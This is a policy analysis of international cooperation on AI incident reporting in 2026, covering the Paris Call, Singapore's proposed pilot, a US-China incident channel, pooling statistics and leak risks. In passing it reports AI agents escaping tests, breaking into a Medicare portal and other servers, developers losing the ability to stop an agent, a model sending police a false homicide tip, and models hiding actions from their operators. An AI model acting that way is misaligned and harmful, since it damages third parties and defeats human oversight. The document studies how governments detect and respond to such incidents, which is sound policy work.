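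Many of the original signatories are Nordic or Baltic countries. The others include Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. Neither the United States nor China signed, so no signatory is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Moonshot, whose models account for the known escapes from tests in 2026. The signatories can share what victims in their countries notice, but they have little power to obtain the developers' records.

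### From New York to Paris

Some countries soon took their requests directly to the companies. On 13 October, K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said that Singapore and several other countries had asked frontier developers for more transparency, according to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026). *Singapore International Cyber Week* (Ng, 2026) reports that they made their requests to Anthropic and OpenAI at a closed meeting during a cybersecurity conference, and that they wanted faster reports when AI systems carry out attacks.

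Norway and Finland held an online meeting of leaders on 28 October. Twelve days later President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted another meeting, which produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries signed on the first day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The version in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine: the original six plus Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

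The Paris text goes further on incidents than the September one. It covers "AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm as well as serious cyber incidents, and it supports a common way of classifying them. Under it, warnings would pass between governments, between companies, and from companies to governments. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, which matters because a company can warn an affected state directly even if its home state stays out. Developers also committed to being able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.

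But on reporting, the signatories only "recognize the value" of these things and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, without agreeing to create one. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak. The criticism is fair, because a company could sign it, report nothing and still claim to be exploring the matter.

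Smaller initiatives have followed. On 12 November, Britain and Norway agreed to work together on AI security and international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that Norway will make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 group of large economies, also in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

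### Singapore's proposed pilot

Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, made the most specific proposal about incidents at the meeting on 28 October. He said that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, while governments and businesses encounter failures of their own when they use the models. Many of those failures harm nobody and fall outside existing reporting rules. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) quotes his comparison with aviation.

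In Wong's pilot, interested countries would first agree on incident categories and on what each report should contain. They would then look for secure ways to collect and exchange reports, and find out what goes wrong, before considering a wider system. He suggested that small groups from different regions take the lead on practical tools. Participation would be voluntary, and countries could protect legitimate security and commercial secrets, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

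Suppose a hospital in Singapore notices that its chatbot has told a patient with chest pain to wait a week, and a nurse corrects the advice in time. The law may not require the hospital to report this, and the model's developer may never hear about it. Under the pilot, the hospital could file a report, and a government elsewhere that had received a similar one could connect the two incidents.

Reports from users would also help with altered copies of open-weight models, but they would have done little about the incidents that led to the September call. Services Australia did not notice the agent in its portal, and nobody outside OpenAI could have seen the message boards on its internal network. The pilot would therefore add to developers' reporting but could not replace it.

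Finland and Norway announced after the meeting that experts from interested countries would continue the work, but gave no timetable. EconoTimes notes that their statement did not say that anyone had accepted or would launch the pilot. The pilot does not appear to have launched by early December. The Paris Call's promise to explore whether a mechanism would help suggests that governments had not yet settled the question Wong wanted to test.

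### Forms, institutes and contact points

A pilot would not have to start from nothing. Wong himself wanted it to use existing work and avoid duplicating it.

| Scheme | What it does about incidents | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| OECD common reporting framework | Sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident | Anyone with a duty to fill in the form |
| International network of AI safety institutes | Helps members compare their methods for testing models | A public role in exchanging incident reports |
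| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | Experts can assess the evidence, and governments can discuss it | Access to confidential records, and a channel for urgent warnings |
| Microsoft's proposals | Would create shared fields, contact points, secure channels and exercises | Governments that have agreed to them |

The OECD published its framework in 2025. dig.watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), summarising a February session in New Delhi, reports that OECD secretary-general Mathias Cormann regards coordinated transparency and incident reporting as the most important safety infrastructure to develop now. Using the framework in the pilot could avoid months of argument about which fields incident reports should include. Near misses would need care, because the OECD classes them separately as hazards.

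The network of institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Paris Call gives it a role in making test results comparable between countries. The network includes the American institute, so it might offer a working-level channel to the US government, which signed neither call. However, institutes such as Britain's depend on developers for access to unreleased models. A developer might be slower to grant that access if the same people also reported its failures to foreign governments, so a separate office should probably handle incident reports.

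The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the dialogue in 2025. The panel's 40 experts write an annual report, which is far too slow to warn a victim. The report could still show governments which kinds of incident are becoming more common, if the panel gets consistent data.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) has the most practical list of proposals. For severe incidents that cross borders, it recommends compatible categories, common fields, a national contact point in each country, secure channels for notification and response, and joint exercises. It also separates three activities that people often treat as one: compulsory reporting of defined critical incidents, practical cooperation to contain them, and protected sharing of near misses, vulnerabilities and warning signs.

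Those distinctions would have helped in the Medicare case, where OpenAI put everything into one email and the recipients treated it as a routine report of a software flaw. Microsoft has a commercial interest in these proposals, since it develops, hosts and sells AI in many countries and would save money if their governments all asked for the same information. That doesn't make the proposals wrong, but governments should check that making rules "compatible" doesn't mean adopting the least demanding ones.

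### Two kinds of cross-border incident

Supporters of cooperation usually begin with the fact that harm crosses borders, which can happen in two ways. An agent run in California can enter a server in Canberra. There is then one victim, and the company running the agent has the records. Or the same model can give bad advice to hospitals in Leeds and Nairobi, causing local harm in each city without either hospital knowing about the other.

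In the first case the victim needs a telephone call, which an agreement between two countries could require without a pool of reports from 22. The second case is a much better argument for a pool, because no single country has enough evidence to tell that the fault is in the model and not in one hospital's instructions.

Cooperation also matters because home states can get the information while affected states bear the harm. But a home state can share only what its companies have told it. In the Medicare case, American officials might have had nothing to share. International sharing therefore depends on home states requiring developers to report incidents, at least those that only the developer can see.

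Countries without large developers have the most to gain from cooperation. The EU can threaten a company with a large fine, but Latvia or Kenya acting alone has little to threaten it with. Companies find it harder to ignore requests from a group, which is presumably why Singapore did not approach them by itself.

The companies would still choose what to disclose, but small countries could check those disclosures against pooled reports from victims. If organisations in three countries reported break-ins by the same model and its developer had disclosed only one, officials would know the disclosure was incomplete and could ask about the others.

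### One form for the same incident

If an agent enters systems in ten countries, and each country has its own form that takes six hours to complete, a company would spend 60 hours on forms. Much of that work would fall to engineers who should be stopping the agent. A common form, with half an hour of extra questions for each country, would reduce the total to 11 hours.

A common form would bring a real saving, but it would not give every country the same rules. OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face to the EU but did not have to report it to California. Countries should probably agree first on how to describe an incident, which is easier than agreeing on which incidents a company must report.

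A common form also makes it possible to give each incident one reference number. Without that number, ten governments could each record the same break-in, and anyone adding up their figures would count it ten times.

### Disclosure and lost contracts

Companies also fear losing customers if they disclose an incident and their rivals don't. Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, thinks countries with different approaches to regulation can still agree on incident reporting and so avoid reckless competition (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

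For example, suppose two rival developers have each had an embarrassing incident. If only one discloses, it loses $50 million in contracts to the other. If both disclose, customers have little reason to switch, and each company loses $5 million.

| | Rival discloses | Rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Company discloses | Loses $5 million | Loses $50 million |
| Company stays silent | Gains $50 million | No change |

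The company is better off staying silent, by $55 million if the rival discloses and by $50 million if it doesn't. A rule requiring disclosure changes this only if breaking it costs more than $55 million on average. If outsiders discover half of all hidden incidents, the fine has to exceed $110 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too low, though the EU's could be high enough for the largest companies.

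A country that imposes such a rule alone puts its own developers at a disadvantage if their rivals elsewhere can stay silent, so countries have good reason to act together. But the rule has to be enforceable, because a voluntary pilot leaves developers with the same reasons to keep quiet. A hospital that reports a fault in somebody else's model has much less business to lose, so Wong's choice to bring in users is sensible for a scheme without penalties.

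### Ten countries and a rare warning sign

The case for pooling reports depends largely on how rare the important signs are. Suppose a model occasionally tries to hide its actions from the organisation running it, and someone in each country notices this once every two years on average. One report could be a mistake or a badly configured test, but two reports of the same behaviour would justify an investigation.

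If the events are independent and happen at a steady average rate, their number in a year follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ events a year, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ) and the chance of seeing exactly one is λe^(−λ). The chance of seeing at least two is therefore:

1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ)

The chance is about 9% for one country (λ = 0.5) and about 96% for ten countries that share every report (λ = 5).

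| Countries sharing reports | Average number of signs a year | Chance of two or more in a year | Average wait for the second sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 9% | 4 years |
| 2 | 1 | 26% | 2 years |
| 5 | 2.5 | 71% | About 10 months |
| 10 | 5 | 96% | About 5 months |
| 20 | 10 | More than 99.9% | Between 2 and 3 months |

Much of the benefit comes from the first few countries, which supports starting with small groups. Going from ten countries to twenty hardly changes the chance of seeing a pattern within a year, though it halves the wait.

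Part of the improvement would happen without sharing. Among ten countries working separately, there is a 61% chance that at least one sees two signs in a year. But the others wouldn't know, including any that had seen only one sign and dismissed it.

The example assumes that every country has the same rate, that nobody counts an event twice, and that someone recognises and reports every sign. The last assumption is the least realistic. If people report only one sign in five, ten countries produce an average of one report a year between them, and the chance of seeing two falls from 96% to 26%, the same as for two countries with perfect reporting. Training hospital staff to recognise a strange failure could therefore help more than recruiting another ten governments.

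Independence is also doubtful, because a faulty update can reach every country on the same day. Suppose the model is sound in half of all years and produces no signs. In the other years it is faulty and averages one sign per country, so the long-run average is still 0.5. The chance that ten countries see a pattern in a given year drops to about 50%, but only because the sound years produce no signs. The ten countries would still see a pattern in almost every faulty year, while a country on its own would see two signs in only 26% of those years.

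Pooling reports across countries also makes it more likely that unrelated incidents will look like a pattern. If unrelated mistakes that look the same on a form occur 0.1 times a year in each country, one country would see at least two in the same year about once every two centuries, but ten countries together would do so in about one year out of four. Reports therefore need enough detail to show whether two events really match, including the exact model version, the agent's instructions and what it did. A form that recorded only "unexpected behaviour" would regularly produce false alarms.

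### Weak standards and early definitions

Countries that want many others to join an agreement have a reason to ask for little. The Paris Call attracted OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft with a reporting section that commits them to almost nothing specific, and Stanciuc points out that the signatories did not agree on shared limits on risk. A weak standard can also spread, as when New York and Illinois adopted California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

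The usual answer is to treat the common standard as a minimum and let any country require more. That should work for reporting, because having to report extra information does not stop a company from selling its product. Companies will still press for a single set of rules, and governments that require more may be accused of damaging international harmony. One advantage of the September call's vagueness is that it leaves room for stronger national rules.

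The Future Society warns that reporting duties without enforcement record incidents faster but do not prevent them. A pilot could easily have this fault. To avoid it, members would need to agree in advance on what happens after two matching reports. For example, a named country could contact the developer within a day and share the developer's reply with the other members.

Governments might also fix their definitions of an incident too early. The experts at The Future Society's meeting disagreed about whether to count near misses, deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended, and diffuse effects such as job losses from rapid automation. A reporting system designed in late 2026 would probably focus on agents that break into computers, because those cases were in the news. It might have no category for the false homicide tip that an Anthropic model sent to the police in Philadelphia.

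This argument supports a trial with an end date rather than a delay. Some definition will become the standard even if governments wait, and The Future Society advises them to help write it so that they do not inherit somebody else's. The pilot could also require a plain description of each event alongside the categories, so that officials could re-sort old reports if the categories turned out to be wrong.

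### Sharing reports without sharing the flaw

The danger of leaks should have had more attention in both calls. A useful account of a break-in may explain how to repeat it. If OpenAI had sent a full description of the Medicare breach to 22 governments in August, all of them would have learned a way into an Australian server that was still online.

The same arithmetic that makes pooling attractive also makes a leak more likely as more governments take part. If each government independently has a 2% chance of leaking a report in a year, the chance that at least one does so is 18% with ten governments and 36% with 22.

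Governments may also want to use the flaws themselves. In 2017 criminals and spies got hold of hacking tools leaked from the US National Security Agency, which had reportedly known for years about one of the Windows flaws the tools exploited. The WannaCry attack used that flaw and disrupted hospitals across England. A member of a reporting scheme could have an intelligence agency that would rather exploit a new weakness than see it repaired.

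These risks justify sending different information to different people. The affected organisation and the software's maker need the technical details at once. Other governments need to know which model was involved, what it did and whether it may still be active, but they can usually wait to learn the method until a fix is available. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already allows a similar delay. A national authority that receives a report of a flaw attackers are exploiting may, in exceptional cases, wait before passing it to others.

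A delay leaves other users of the same faulty software exposed, so it should last days rather than months. Some weaknesses cannot be fixed quickly. If the report describes a way to bypass the training of a widely used open-weight model, nobody can correct every copy, and the governments that receive the details will have to keep them secret for as long as people use the model.

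## The United States and China: obstacles to sharing incident reports

Neither the United States nor China had signed the September call when Finland and Norway published it, and neither appears to have joined since. Both also stayed out of the Paris Call. Four days after the September call, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, so they are open to some sharing. They have not explained how the channel will work.

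### What the two governments have agreed

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, President Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 already aimed to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. It also calls for improving the federal government's capacity to respond to AI incidents, so the American objection is mainly to global control.

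China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published the same month, gives the UN a central role and supports sharing information about AI threats. These stated positions are close to the September call, which makes China's absence from it harder to explain. One possible reason is that China has proposed its own international AI organisation, based in Shanghai, and may not want to support a rival.

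The bilateral talks began with a general promise to hold a dialogue on AI, which China's foreign ministry announced after Trump visited Beijing in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, economic officials met in New York and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reported. Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, after which both governments published a list of results.

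The Xinhua and White House lists of what the two countries agreed are almost identical, and neither defines an incident. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes an "AI Dialogue" and a "communication channel for AI incidents". The White House version, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI".

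On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

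Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which mentions no progress on the channel. The next day Bessent announced that both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how human involvement would work in practice.

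### China's deadlines and emergency plans

China's domestic deadlines for reporting cyber incidents are much shorter than those in Europe or the American states. Under rules in force since November 2025, an operator of critical infrastructure must report a serious incident within one hour. Central government bodies have two hours, and other network operators have four. An incident counts as serious if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people. An operator that doesn't yet know the cause can send the basic facts first and add the rest later.

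These rules would require a report if an AI agent did major damage to a Chinese network, but the duty to report falls on the organisation whose network is harmed. If an agent run by a Chinese developer broke into a hospital's network in Kenya, the developer's network would still be working normally, so the rules would probably not require a report. The Chinese government could then be as unaware of the break-in as American officials may have been of the Medicare breach.

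Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe how China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents with earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". TC260, a government committee on cybersecurity standards, followed with a non-binding guide for companies that offer generative AI. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and covers the phases of preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. It recommends automatic, real-time monitoring of models' inputs and outputs.

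A separate 2023 regulation does bind companies. They must register a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, and pass a security assessment, before offering it to the public. But the regulation exempts models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so it has much the same gap for internal research models as the EU's AI Act.

Chinese developers have mostly made general promises. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed safety commitments in December 2024, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. They promised to test models before release and address security flaws promptly. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, went further with a framework that sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that should stop development or release. The framework is a template that developers are not obliged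 to adopt.

Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make such policies compulsory. A developer would specify in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for, what result would trigger stronger safeguards, and what those safeguards are. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes. Prioritizing prevention is sensible, but it means the proposal offers less guidance on whom a developer in Beijing should contact once its agent has gained access to someone else's server.

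### Secrecy on both sides

The US order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 applied only to foreign nationals, and the government cited national security and cybersecurity to justify it. Fast Company Middle East reported that Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. When an incident affects another country, the investigators there are nearly always foreign nationals to the US. If one of those models had broken into a server in Canberra that month, Australian investigators would have needed an exemption, or an American to operate the model for them, before they could try to reproduce what it had done.

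Since 2021 China has barred people from giving details of an undisclosed software flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Later that year an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used free program, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The industry ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. A Chinese developer whose AI agent discovered an undisclosed flaw could still warn the maker, but could not legally send the details to a group of foreign governments.

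Trade restrictions are another obstacle. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to relations after Shenzhen. A thorough incident report would describe the hardware the agent ran on, and a Chinese company using chips that the US government did not want it to have would have a strong reason not to disclose them to American readers.

A first warning can leave out most of these secrets. The owner of a hacked server needs to know when the AI agent got in, which accounts it used and whether it is still there. The chips, the training methods and the model's full abilities matter later, if at all.

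### Antitrust law and trade secrets

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown in AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

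The lawsuit is a weak reason not to share incident reports. It concerns an alleged agreement to slow down, which could leave customers with fewer or worse products. Describing how an agent escaped from a sandbox does not have that effect. In 2014 the two American competition agencies advised that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The 2015 law on sharing this information, which is due to expire in December, exempts such sharing from antitrust law. Incidents that are not cyber threats, such as Anthropic's false homicide tip, have no comparable exemption.

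Companies face more antitrust risk when they decide together how to respond to an incident, for instance by all suspending the same kind of product. They can avoid most of this risk by reporting separately to a public body, which then passes on the warning. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be enough for incident reports, and a U.S. exemption would not protect a company from European or Chinese competition authorities.

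Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle. OpenAI gave them as a reason for several cuts to METR's report, even though it had chosen METR as an investigator itself. OpenAI would be even more careful with a report that might reach a Chinese competitor. In January 2025 it said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained a model on the output of OpenAI's models. An agent's transcript is also model output, and it shows how the developer builds its tests.

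But the 1,300 or so transcripts that METR's investigators had would be a very small training set. The design of the tests is probably the more valuable secret, and a short account of the agent's behaviour would reveal little of it. Chinese companies are no more forthcoming. Zhang and colleagues mention that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication without publishing the results.

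### "AI incidents" and "SI incidents"

Washington and Beijing could both use their channel in good faith and still report different kinds of events. The voluntary American practices of October cover cases where an agent compromises the limits on its task, even if no outsider is affected. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which researchers in Beijing wrote for the international organisation based there, defines an incident by its consequences, such as injury, disrupted infrastructure or lost property. OpenAI's message boards in May would count as an incident under the American practices but not under the Beijing definition.

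The TC260 guide takes its ten categories from a Chinese cybersecurity standard that includes incidents involving prohibited content. A chatbot circulating banned political material could therefore count as a security incident in China. American officials would not want to receive alerts about political speech or be seen acting on them.

The two governments could start sharing reports before they agree on a general definition of an incident. They could begin with a few events that both would count as incidents: an agent from one country enters a system in the other without permission, a developer loses the ability to stop an agent, or a thief copies the weights of a very capable closed model. They could decide later how to treat chatbots.

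### An alert that Beijing might not believe

Suppose the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal in June had entered a Chinese health ministry website instead. China's security staff would have seen someone using an unknown flaw to run commands on a government server, with the traffic coming from the United States. They would probably have suspected an American intelligence agency. If OpenAI discovered in August what had happened, the US government could use the new channel to explain that the intruder was a research agent looking for statistics on medicines.

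That call is the best argument for having a channel, but it also shows the channel's main weakness, which is that neither country can verify what the other reports. A spy agency would want to be able to blame a runaway AI agent for its own operation. China could not inspect OpenAI's servers to check such a claim, and the United States could not inspect a Chinese developer's servers if the roles were reversed.

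The victim of an intrusion can check part of an alert without inspections. The sender can give the times of the intrusion, the commands the agent ran and the files it opened, and the victim can compare these with its own logs. An accurate list doesn't prove that nobody ordered the intrusion, since a spy would have the same list. But a government that reports an intrusion the victim had not noticed is giving up secrecy that a spy would normally want to keep, which should count in its favour. The claim that nobody gave the order would also become less believable if a government made it often.

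An absence of alerts is much harder to check. A state that receives none cannot tell whether there were no incidents, whether the other government is hiding them, or whether that government doesn't know about them. The public learned about the hijacked German wiki only because outsiders found it.

American testers examined Kimi K3 before its weights were released, and anyone can now run it, but Chinese researchers cannot examine or run OpenAI's internal models. An agreement that relied on outsiders to test each side's models would therefore require a bigger concession from the Americans, who are the less willing party.

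### Too few people to answer

The World Internet Conference report compares how well 24 countries are prepared for the risks of advanced AI, using 22 indicators and public information up to the end of August 2026. Most have set up institutions, but they do worse at technical evaluation, checking whether companies comply, and holding anyone accountable. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) have reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report also finds clear gaps in emergency response, learning from incidents, and exchanging information and holding exercises across borders.

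The real position may be worse, because public documents show that an arrangement exists, not that it works. Australia had a mailbox for security reports, but an email from OpenAI sat there unopened for more than a day. The report also excludes military AI, and its sample is not meant as a ranking. Its contributors included people from Chinese companies, among them Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, and from European universities and safety groups. Their affiliations are no reason to dismiss the report's main finding, which is unflattering to most of the countries it covers.

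A shortage of staff is a stronger objection to some kinds of cooperation than to others. Reading thousands of agent transcripts requires a lot of computing power and specialists, who are scarce even at the EU's AI Office. Answering a telephone requires neither, so a small country could publish a contact that its existing cyber emergency team covers, and borrow experts from a neighbour or a regional centre for difficult cases.

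### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) they named no algorithms and did not disclose their methods. They had told the US government first. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

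Different people therefore learned different amounts:

| Who | What they are known to have received |
|---|---|
| US government | Notice before the public |
| US operators of the most sensitive networks | Advice on 2 December to speed up the move to the new standards |
| Britain | A briefing from the US government, after which its cyber agency confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use |
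| Everyone else | The public statement of 5 December |

The Record reported that Britain had confirmed the finding. Because a second government with its own cryptographers has vouched for it, countries that had no briefing don't have to rely entirely on two companies with a commercial interest in impressive results.

There was a good case for withholding the details. A company can patch a faulty server in a day, but replacing the cryptography in banks, telephones and power stations takes years, and publishing the method would help attackers throughout that time. Organizations can also follow the most useful advice, to move to the new standards sooner, without knowing the flaw. Both companies have moved their own deadline to the first half of 2027.

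Countries that haven't been given the details have to decide how much to spend on an urgent replacement without knowing which of their systems are at risk. This is especially awkward for China, whose government and banks use national algorithms such as SM2 and cannot tell from the statement whether those are weak too. The US government knows about a weakness in other people's cryptography while running one of the world's largest electronic intelligence agencies. Foreign governments will wonder whether the secrecy serves only defence, and they have no way to find out.

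Vagueness also harmed the public. Bitcoin fell sharply, and people learned only from a report in the *Financial Times* that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance. The companies could have said so themselves without helping an attacker much.

It is doubtful whether any of this was an "AI incident". The models did what researchers had asked them to do, nobody was hurt and no agent escaped. Most of the definitions governments are discussing would exclude it, and a channel for serious incidents involving one side's models probably would too. The list of things to report therefore needs a separate entry for discoveries by AI models that endanger other countries' systems.

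### What each obstacle blocks

Cooperation on incidents can range from a list of telephone numbers to a treaty, and an obstacle to one form may not affect another. The ratings below are rough judgements based on the cases above.

| Obstacle | Contact list | Prompt notice | Shared lessons | Joint investigation | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security secrecy | None | Some | A lot | A lot | Some |
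| Competition law | None | None | Some | None | None |
| Trade secrets | None | Some | Some | A lot | Some |
| Differing definitions | None | Some | A lot | Some | A lot |
| No means of checking | None | Some | Some | Some | A lot |
| Too few experts | Some | Some | A lot | A lot | Some |

The United States and China could exchange a contact list with almost no difficulty. If they still haven't named anyone several months from now, the most likely reason will be that one of them doesn't care enough. Prompt notice of incidents is harder but possible, since a short first message reduces each obstacle. Joint investigation is unrealistic for now because it would require one government to let the other's experts read the records of its most valuable companies.

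Binding rules also face a political obstacle, in addition to those in the table. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The federal government doesn't yet require American developers to report incidents, and it is unlikely to promise China more than it requires of them.

### Agreements between enemies

People who favour a US-China arrangement often point to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange warnings despite having thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other. The two countries set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow in 1963, after urgent messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

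A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer model for sharing AI incident reports. The two countries agreed to notify each other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The agreement did not provide for inspectors, but each side had a strong interest in sending the warning because the other might otherwise mistake an accident for an attack. If an American AI agent were operating out of control in a Chinese power company's network, the United States would have a similar but weaker reason to warn China.

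In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules for ships and aircraft shadowing one another at sea, a practice that had led to collisions. They also agreed to meet every year to review what had gone wrong. The agreement left out submerged submarines, whose movements both navies wanted to hide, but American officers still credited it with a marked fall in dangerous encounters. An agreement to share reports of AI incidents could likewise be useful even if governments never reported their secret operations. One that covered only commercial developers would have applied to nearly every known incident of 2026.

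The yearly meetings may have mattered as much as the rules, since officers who knew each other found it easier to sort out the next case. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an AI emergency. They wrote their paper, *Before the first AI crisis*, for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect because those weapons belonged to governments, which knew where they were. Companies own most powerful AI agents, so an official on the hotline can pass on only what a company has reported.

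China has also tended to cut off communication when relations are bad. It cancelled several military dialogues in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister would not take a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel that only ministers can use could fail in the same way when it is most needed.

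It would be safer to give the job to technical staff, such as the two countries' cyber emergency teams, and to agree that the line stays open during disputes about other issues. The armed forces are separately working on a memorandum on crisis communication, so the two governments also have to decide which line to use when an AI agent enters a military network. Both teams could practise with invented incidents, including one in which the receiving side doesn't believe the message. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could announce who will answer calls and set a date for the first test.
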